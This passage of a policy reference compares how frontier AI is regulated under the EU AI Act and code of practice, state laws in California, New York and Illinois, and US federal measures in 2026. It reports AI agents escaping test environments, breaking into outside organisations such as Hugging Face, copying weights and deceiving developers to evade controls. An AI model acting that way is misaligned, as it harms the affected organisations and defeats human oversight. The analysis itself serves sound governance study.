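Agreed measures can thus miss an important risk, but a bank supervisor who suspects a problem can estimate the likely loss from the bonds' prices and maturities. Supervisors can also study many past failures, including those of more than 400 US banks between 2008 and 2012, and check which warning signs came before those failures.

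Frontier AI has no comparable measure and no comparable record of catastrophes. Test scores can vary widely with the setup and how much the model reasons, as GPT-6 Astra's did. Even if testers agreed on a method, nobody could say what score on a test of dangerous skills corresponds to a 1% chance of disaster.

Capital also protects a bank against losses that nobody foresaw, because $8 million of capital absorbs the first $8 million of losses, whatever their cause. AI developers have no comparable general safeguard. Money set aside for damages could compensate some victims, but it would not stop a pathogen from spreading.

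Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the main task for now is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. If so, the most useful things to borrow from banking are regular reports and examiners with access to the company, while numerical limits like capital ratios would have to wait. The examiners would need to understand what they were examining, and the Cato Institute describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI risks. It points to FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, as an example of a system that draws on industry expertise.

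## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act starts from the product, as drug regulation does, and gives a company the heaviest duties only if it provides a certain kind of model. A voluntary code of practice adds duties about the company's management, staff and security. The Act is the most developed model-level law in force, so it is the best test of how far such a law can regulate the company behind a model.

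### Two tiers of models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its *provider*, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Article 53). A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54). Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

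Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The duties do not mention a board or a risk officer, but they say the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models below the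 state of the art may pose systemic risks because of their reach or scaffolding, so designation could in principle cover a weaker model that becomes dangerous as part of a well-built system.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects the provider to estimate the model's training compute before the main pretraining run starts. In the notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example because forecast benchmark scores fall well short of the frontier, but not because its safeguards have removed the risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

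Because the test compares a model with the best of its time, a provider may have a better argument for keeping its model out of the upper tier as the frontier advances. This keeps the tier small, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better one appears. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks through secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

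This trigger is more flexible than SB 1047's. A model that reached the frontier with 8 × 10^24 operations would have high-impact capabilities, so its provider would owe the Article 55 duties. But the guidelines currently tie the duty to notify to compute, so the provider might not have to tell the Commission that the model exists. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't show whether any took fewer than 10^25.

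### Which operations count

The guidelines answer many of the questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about how to count computing. A provider should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, and every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. The count includes computing used to generate synthetic data, even data the developer discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments that gave the researchers only knowledge, and the training of a parent model used in distillation.

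Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. Another model of the same size generated 3 trillion of those tokens, and it generated another 3 trillion that the developer discarded. Generating all 6 trillion took 2 × 10^11 × (6 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The total is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Without the discarded text, it would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under. If the synthetic text were publicly accessible, none of the compute used to generate it would count.

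Such precision is a little artificial, because the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Distillation matters much more. The 30-billion-parameter model described earlier, which learned from a far larger one, would count as using about 10^24 operations under these rules, a tenth of the threshold.

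### One model for life, and the one-third rule

The guidelines avoid most of the "new model" problem through how they define a model. A model begins with its large pretraining run, and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of that model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions, notes that further work by the original provider never creates a new model. A developer that updates a model's weights every week therefore has one model to keep assessing, and gains nothing by calling a change minor or renaming the result.

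The definition may also cover some distilled models. The European Commission mentions distillation as one reason for reading "model" broadly. A small model that a provider distils from its own large one might therefore count as part of the large model, but a copy distilled by a rival would not.

A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working measure is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute.

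Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a medical software firm then trains it further on clinical records with 5 × 10^24. The limit is a third of the original figure, or 2 × 10^25, so the firm is far below it and the original developer remains the only provider. But if the developer has kept its figure private and the firm can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. The same work now exceeds the limit, so the firm must notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55.

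The Commission conceded in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold. Some worrying modifications, such as removing the safeguards from published weights, need very little computing. The Commission could still apply its underlying test to these, since the threshold is only indicative. Scaffold changes don't count towards the threshold, though a firm that makes them may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

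### What the code adds

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Developers already knew much of the material from their own frameworks, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a late draft with what leading companies had already promised.

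The trigger for every commitment is a model. The table sorts them by what the signatory must examine or organise.

| Commitments | Object | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Safety and security framework | The company's methods for managing risk across its models | Company |
| 2 to 5: Identifying, analysing and judging risks, and adding safeguards | Each model, in all its relevant versions | Model |
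| 6: Security | Weights and the infrastructure, networks and staff around them | Both |
| 7: Model Reports | Usually one model, or several if their assessments depend on each other | Model |
| 8: Responsibilities, resources and risk culture | Board, executives and staff | Company |
| 9: Serious incidents | Company-wide tracking, with reports on the model involved | Company, mostly |
| 10: Records and publication | Mostly each model, plus key decisions about risk | Model, mostly |

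A Model Report contains the evaluation results, the safeguards and a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable. The company should give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can allow a short delay. The framework covers more than one model. The company must use it to set out who is responsible for what, and to estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The company must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it.

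The code of practice (Samwald et al.) is more specific about management than any of the developers' own documents. A signatory must assign responsibilities from the board down to operational teams, and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. It can meet the first requirement by having a board committee oversee risk, making the executives who run research or products responsible for it, and appointing another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who runs neither. An audit function then reports to the board on whether the arrangements work. Google DeepMind's one paragraph on governance would not by itself show all this.

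If a company dissolved its safety committee, it would have to update the framework, explain the change in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The Office would learn of the change even if the company had no new model that year, but only afterwards, and the code gives the Office no power to veto it.

Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture" among staff, but this commitment is weaker than it looks because the code lists concrete practices only as examples. They include anonymous staff surveys, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. EU whistleblower law applies separately.

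The security commitment closely resembles the hypothetical vetting rule from the start of this reference. One model's status leads to background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, integrity tests for staff, and checks for tampering with training data. But most of these measures protect weights rather than methods. A signatory must tell the AI Office about new architectures that materially advance the state of the art, but no commitment specifically requires it to protect them from theft.

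The code sets deadlines for the Act's brief duty to report serious incidents. A company must report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of the model's involvement. The European Commission partly fills the gap that LawAI identified in the Act's definition of "serious incident". It reads the duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including those in which a model copies its own weights out of storage. For other harms, it uses the list that the Act gives for AI systems.

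### Scaffolds, tools and internal use

The safety chapter applies to models rather than systems, but the evaluations it requires involve much of the system around the model. Testers must adapt the scaffold, tools and inference compute to draw out what the model can do. Their testing must match the skill of likely misusers and the setups customers are likely to use, including those already common for similar models. Testing GPT-6 Astra only on the bare ARC-AGI-3 interface would not meet this standard if stronger setups were known and relevant.

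The duty continues after release. A company that has signed the code must update a Model Report when new tools, more inference compute or a change in how systems use the model materially undermines the report's case that the risks are acceptable. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to the public. It must also send an update on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The code therefore covers many scaffold changes that the one-third rule does not, though a company can assess only the outside systems that it knows about or can foresee.

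Internal use is a harder case. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include the developer's own, and a signatory may continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to build, oversee or test other models. But the company need not complete the full assessment or the report until it is about to release the model. Before then, it must run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or number of users. If a company used a model internally for six months, it would have to consider the risks throughout, but the AI Office might see only the first notice that the model was coming.

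Even that applies only if the Act covers the model. The legal definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is used internally in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether using a model for AI research qualifies. A lawyer could argue that a model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is essential to it, but the argument is much weaker for a model that only looks for new training methods.

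The Act may also cover an unreleased model through the rule of one model for life. If a company has released a model and is testing a more heavily trained version from the same pretraining run, the guidelines treat both as one model, which is already on the market. This doesn't apply to a version from a new pretraining run. So if two equally capable agents broke out of the same test environment, the Act might clearly cover only one of them.

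### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore grows with the company, whereas SB 1047 would have tied it to the cost of the model's computing.

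The Commission unit that evaluates models is small for the job, with 36 people according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence about a company that no model evaluation would produce.

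Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way and can expect more requests.

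The first serious test concerns the Hugging Face break-in and a similar case from the summer, in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies and sent them formal requests after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Google has since disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model.

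The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pretraining run until the model is retired. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. That suggests the Commission thinks the Act covers at least some accidents during testing. Other lawyers disagree or are unsure, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

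The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, did not postpone these powers. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that, besides delaying the rules for listed sensitive uses, the package postponed those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The use-based part of the Act has therefore fallen behind the model-based part.

### Is the model an adequate unit?

A defender of the Act can point out that it uses models mostly to identify which companies to regulate. The 10^25 threshold is low enough that any developer training large models near the frontier probably has at least one in the upper tier. The Act would cover the startup from the earlier comparison, which a $1 billion spending threshold exempts. A covered company that follows the code has many of the duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, including a risk executive, board oversight, regular reports and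 security checks on staff. It also has to test models in realistic systems, and cannot avoid its duties by renaming them. Regulating by company instead would add little and would miss some small developers.

Most of that argument is sound, but it relies on a code that companies can decline to sign. The European Commission refers to governance measures "required under Article 55(1)", so a company outside the code would still have to show that it has some. It would be much harder to prove that Article 55 requires a particular committee or an independent risk executive. The code could also change more easily than the Act, since it is meant to last only until formal technical standards replace it.

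The critics' better argument is that the law is limited in what it can do before a release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market. The Commission's strongest remedies have the same limit. Its spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but there is nothing to recall when the model that broke into another company was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can say it has shut a model down and moved to a different one, which leaves open how to prevent the next incident.

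This problem lies more in when developers must meet their duties than in the choice to regulate by model. Lawmakers could keep the model as the trigger, drop the research exception once a model can act on outside systems, and require the first full report before internal use. A model-level law could also include Pandit's suggestion that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes a safety problem.

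Changing the timing would not help when the danger does not come from a particular model. The code's duties, even those on boards and risk culture, concern systemic risks "stemming from" the signatory's models. A company that doubled the pace of its research with five modest tools would have to describe its use of AI in development in its next Model Report, and perhaps revise its forecasts, but no commitment would require it to measure the overall pace or to slow down. The code also would not clearly protect a training method the company had not yet used in any model.

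## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires several company-level duties that the EU leaves to a voluntary code. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. All three laws apply to a company only once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. But many of the duties cover the company's conduct between releases, so the laws are hybrids of model and company regulation.

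### The two tests in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines two classes of company. A *frontier developer* has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

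An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. Suppose a laboratory earns $200 million a year and a retailer with $40 billion in revenue holds a controlling stake in it. The laboratory counts as large as soon as it starts training a frontier model. If the retailer owned a tenth of the shares and didn't control the laboratory, its revenue wouldn't count. Nor does the revenue of a cloud company that invests heavily in a developer without controlling it.

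A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are small. The revenue test applies anew each year, based on the previous year's revenue. A startup that earns $100 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 therefore does not count as large until January 2028, however capable its models are before then.

The statute is less clear about companies that fine-tune another company's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks it seems to count the computing used in the original training as well. Airbnb uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, so if it fine-tuned a large enough one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing it used. But if the original training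 does not count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer products close to the frontier without being covered by the law.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Airbnb did not use the computing power that Alibaba used to train the original model, so it has a better defence than Curl suggests. On Curl's reading, a few hours of fine-tuning a large enough model would make a company a frontier developer, whereas the EU's one-third rule does not cover companies that make small changes.

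### What the duties cover

The table sorts SB 53's main duties by who owes them and what they cover.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it covers | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk assessments | Each new or substantially modified frontier model, at release | Model |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Methods, security and governance across the company's frontier models | Company |
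| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The company's own use of its frontier models | Company |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | Serious incidents involving any of its frontier models | Company, mostly |
| Whistleblower protection | Every frontier developer; large ones add an anonymous channel | Staff who report dangers or violations | Company |

A smaller developer's transparency report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and need not contain anything about danger. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders took part in them. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

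The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and internal use. SB 53 sets no standard for any of them, so each company decides what to promise. It must then keep those promises, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. If the company changes its framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that dissolved a safety committee described in its framework would therefore have to tell the public, though only afterwards. This would apply even in a year when it trained no models. If the framework never mentioned the committee, the company might not have to tell the public at all.

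Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to writing such reports, says that developers have significant discretion over the contents, especially under the minimal wording of the California and New York laws.

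Nearly all these duties concern only frontier models. The framework, the summaries and the incident reports cover those models, and the transparency report is due when a company releases one. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, but its smaller models remain outside most of the law. Although Anthropic is very probably covered, it has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 did not require it to publish risk assessments for those models or to report incidents involving them, though the statute encourages companies to report such incidents.

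The whistleblower protections in SB 53 are the exception, because they cover catastrophic risk from any *foundation model*, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. This difference seems to be left over from an earlier draft. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from the month it passed, lists the removal of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes made in response to opponents. Before that change, the duties would have been closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, with one trigger applying them to all of a developer's general-purpose models.

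The whistleblower provisions cover many models but protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, and the committee's list shows that contractors also lost protection. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report legal violations, and a dangerous decision may not break any law.

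SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the statute. The maximum for a large developer is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which the EU could fine up to $300 million.

### New York's version

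New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The original version set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models. It also had its own definition of a safety incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes as tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

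The amendment of March 2026 replaced all this with California's wording. The Carnegie Endowment notes that New York copied even most of the legislative findings. The change makes things easier for companies, which can write one framework for both states, but it narrows New York's law in two ways. A developer that had spent $120 million on training and earned nothing would have met the old cost test, but has only the basic duties under the new test. And a small model distilled from a frontier model is no longer covered unless its own training passes 10^26 operations, which will almost never happen.

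New York's additions mostly concern the company. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a statement with this office listing the names they do business under, their addresses and, if they are privately held, everyone who has owned 5% or more in the past five years. They must renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes. They also pay a levy towards the office's costs.

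The ownership statement could help a regulator check whether a developer is large, since that can depend on who controls it. But only companies that already accept that they are large submit the statement, so it won't by itself reveal a company that has wrongly left itself out.

New York's office can also make rules, including further reporting requirements after an incident. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The New York office will therefore find it easier to close a gap in reporting, but a company-wide duty, such as a limit on the pace of research, would still need a new statute.

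### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor. California's SB 53 once had a similar requirement, to start in 2030, but the legislature removed it. Instead of an audit, California and New York require a company to describe how it approaches using third parties, and the company can satisfy this duty by promising very little.

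Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and honest public statements. The report must contain:

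- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its obligations and given them real power;
- the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

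The assessment of internal controls is the most clearly entity-level duty in the three laws. An auditor can't do it by testing a model. If research teams ignored their company's chief risk officer, the audit might find the problem even if every transparency report looked fine. The assessment would also be due in a year when the company released no models.

Otherwise, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises to test every model for six weeks and stops after five weeks must explain the deviation, but one that promises "appropriate" testing may pass after testing for a day. The audit also does not directly cover the separate sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, although a framework must describe how the company responds to incidents.

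The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act gives them no clear right to the full text, so an official who wanted to see the redacted parts might have to sue.

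The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer picks and pays the auditor. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53's thresholds cover only a handful of companies, and Illinois uses the same thresholds. An auditor that loses one client may therefore lose a large part of its market, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

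Illinois also requires large developers to file an ownership statement, renew it every year, and each pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act lists no safety grounds for refusing a company, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

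Small differences in wording also affect whether a law covers the company or the model. California defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, and Illinois as someone who "trains" one. A company that trained its last frontier model in 2027 could argue in 2029 that Illinois no longer covers it. A court might well disagree, but California's wording avoids the argument. Illinois also protects whistleblowers only when they report risks from frontier models, so staff worried about a smaller model have less protection than they would in California.

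| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

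In *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute report on the three laws, Bailey (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to let companies write their own frameworks but a weaker reason not to audit them, because an audit against a company's current promises can keep up with the technology as well as those promises do. On audits, Illinois has improved on California without prescribing anything technical.

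CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed some on computing providers and auditors. The laws therefore don't cover a startup that builds a powerful system on someone else's model, and they don't require data centres to report the training runs that might show which developers have used more than 10^26 operations.

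### The first year in California

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to show how it works in practice, and much of that evidence is confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents to comply with the law. Incident reports and summaries of internal use go to the state through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised figures on incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The state appears to have taken no public enforcement action as of early December 2026.

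The best evidence so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the state said was below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: theft of or tampering with weights that injures or kills someone, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* observes that this clause decides whether an event can be reportable before anyone is harmed. A model that breaks into another company's systems without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone falls outside all four.

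The choice between regulating models and regulating companies had little to do with this failure. A law triggered by research spending would also have missed the break-in if it had used the same definition of an incident. The legislature had narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm shortly before passing SB 53, again to answer opponents. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, so their shorter 72-hour reporting deadlines would not have applied to the break-in.

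*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, treats the law as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and then checks what they report. The report calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, to build its capacity for evaluations, and to prepare for AI research that runs without people. A law with this purpose has a serious problem if it does not collect the facts of the year's best-known incident.

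California may soon go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the state's November recommendations, which call for California to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Standards, tests and shutdowns can all apply to one model at a time, but a cap on automated research would probably have to apply to the company as a whole. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed two narrower bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors.

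### Whether the revenue test changes the unit

The $500 million test is based on a company's revenue, but it does little to make SB 53 a company-level law because it can only exclude companies. A company that has never trained or started training a frontier model isn't covered, however high its revenue. If California removed the test, a startup with one frontier model and no revenue would have to write a framework, but each duty would still cover the same things it does now.

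The revenue test is more than an ordinary small-business exemption because it determines who owes the framework and the summaries of internal use, the law's main company-level duties, and counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. A developer therefore can't avoid those duties by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. But the duties themselves, rather than the revenue test, make SB 53 partly a company-level law, as does the rule that a frontier developer keeps that status in years when it trains no large model.

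The revenue test also poorly fits the legislature's stated purpose in SB 53's findings, which was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute test was already supposed to exclude those companies. The revenue test exempts small companies *at* the frontier, whose models can be as dangerous as those of larger companies.

The Department of Technology could say so in its first recommendations on the definitions, which are due by 1 January 2027. The statute requires it to aim the term "large frontier developer" at "well-resourced" companies, and a startup that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing is well resourced by any normal standard. Singer and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

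Curl suggests counting all the computing behind a model, including the original training, but covering only companies with a substantial business in developing AI. The law would then apply to Google and Microsoft but not to Airbnb. When a developer distils a smaller model from a larger one, he would also consider counting the larger model's computing. A test of the company's business would be a better filter than revenue because it depends on what the company does rather than what it earns. But it would only exclude companies that the computing threshold already covers, so a developer that had kept every model below 10^26 operations would remain outside the law.

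A proposed ballot measure would have made the larger change. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which assesses such measures for California's voters, described the measure's plan for an independent commission with authority over "frontier AI companies". It defined these as organisations that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain thresholds of scale. Companies would be covered because of their research activity, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, and the scale thresholds would only narrow the group.

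## Federal controls and bills in the United States in 2026

Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI. In 2026 the federal government mostly dealt with individual models, using a voluntary scheme and a trade power Congress wrote for other purposes. The main proposed statutes would cover much more of a developer's conduct, but each still starts from the compute used to train a model.

### Controls on particular models

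Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the White House's executive order on advanced AI to 1 June. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes how the White House pulled an earlier draft at the last minute. Officials had struggled to agree on the order. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, favoured little or no regulation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles preferred a voluntary preview of new models, which is close to what the president signed.

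The order calls for a framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Because access is tied to release, the government would learn little about internal use and would never see a model that a company doesn't release. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the government would first see it in the sixth month.

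On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that the administration regularly prevents releases based on criteria it has not specified.

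Both interventions were about who could use particular models. Anthropic could presumably go on using Mythos for its own research, and there is no sign that either company had to change its security, testing or oversight of staff. Export controls could also restrict work inside a company, because US law treats some transfers of technology to foreign employees as exports, but the reported effects of the June directive were on access to the two models.

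Naming models avoids one weakness of a compute threshold, since the Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 without knowing how many operations Anthropic had used to train it. But developers can't plan for a rule whose criteria they don't know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the government needs the power to take a model down before arguing about it. But he calls the June action a terrible, ad hoc way to do this and says it damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He would prefer a formal mechanism that a company could quickly challenge in court.

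The order and its voluntary framework remain in place, though The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### The FRONTIER Act's nested tests

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the House *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers. The test for the first tier is based on a model, and the tests for the higher tiers also include the finances of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

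| Tier | Model test | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

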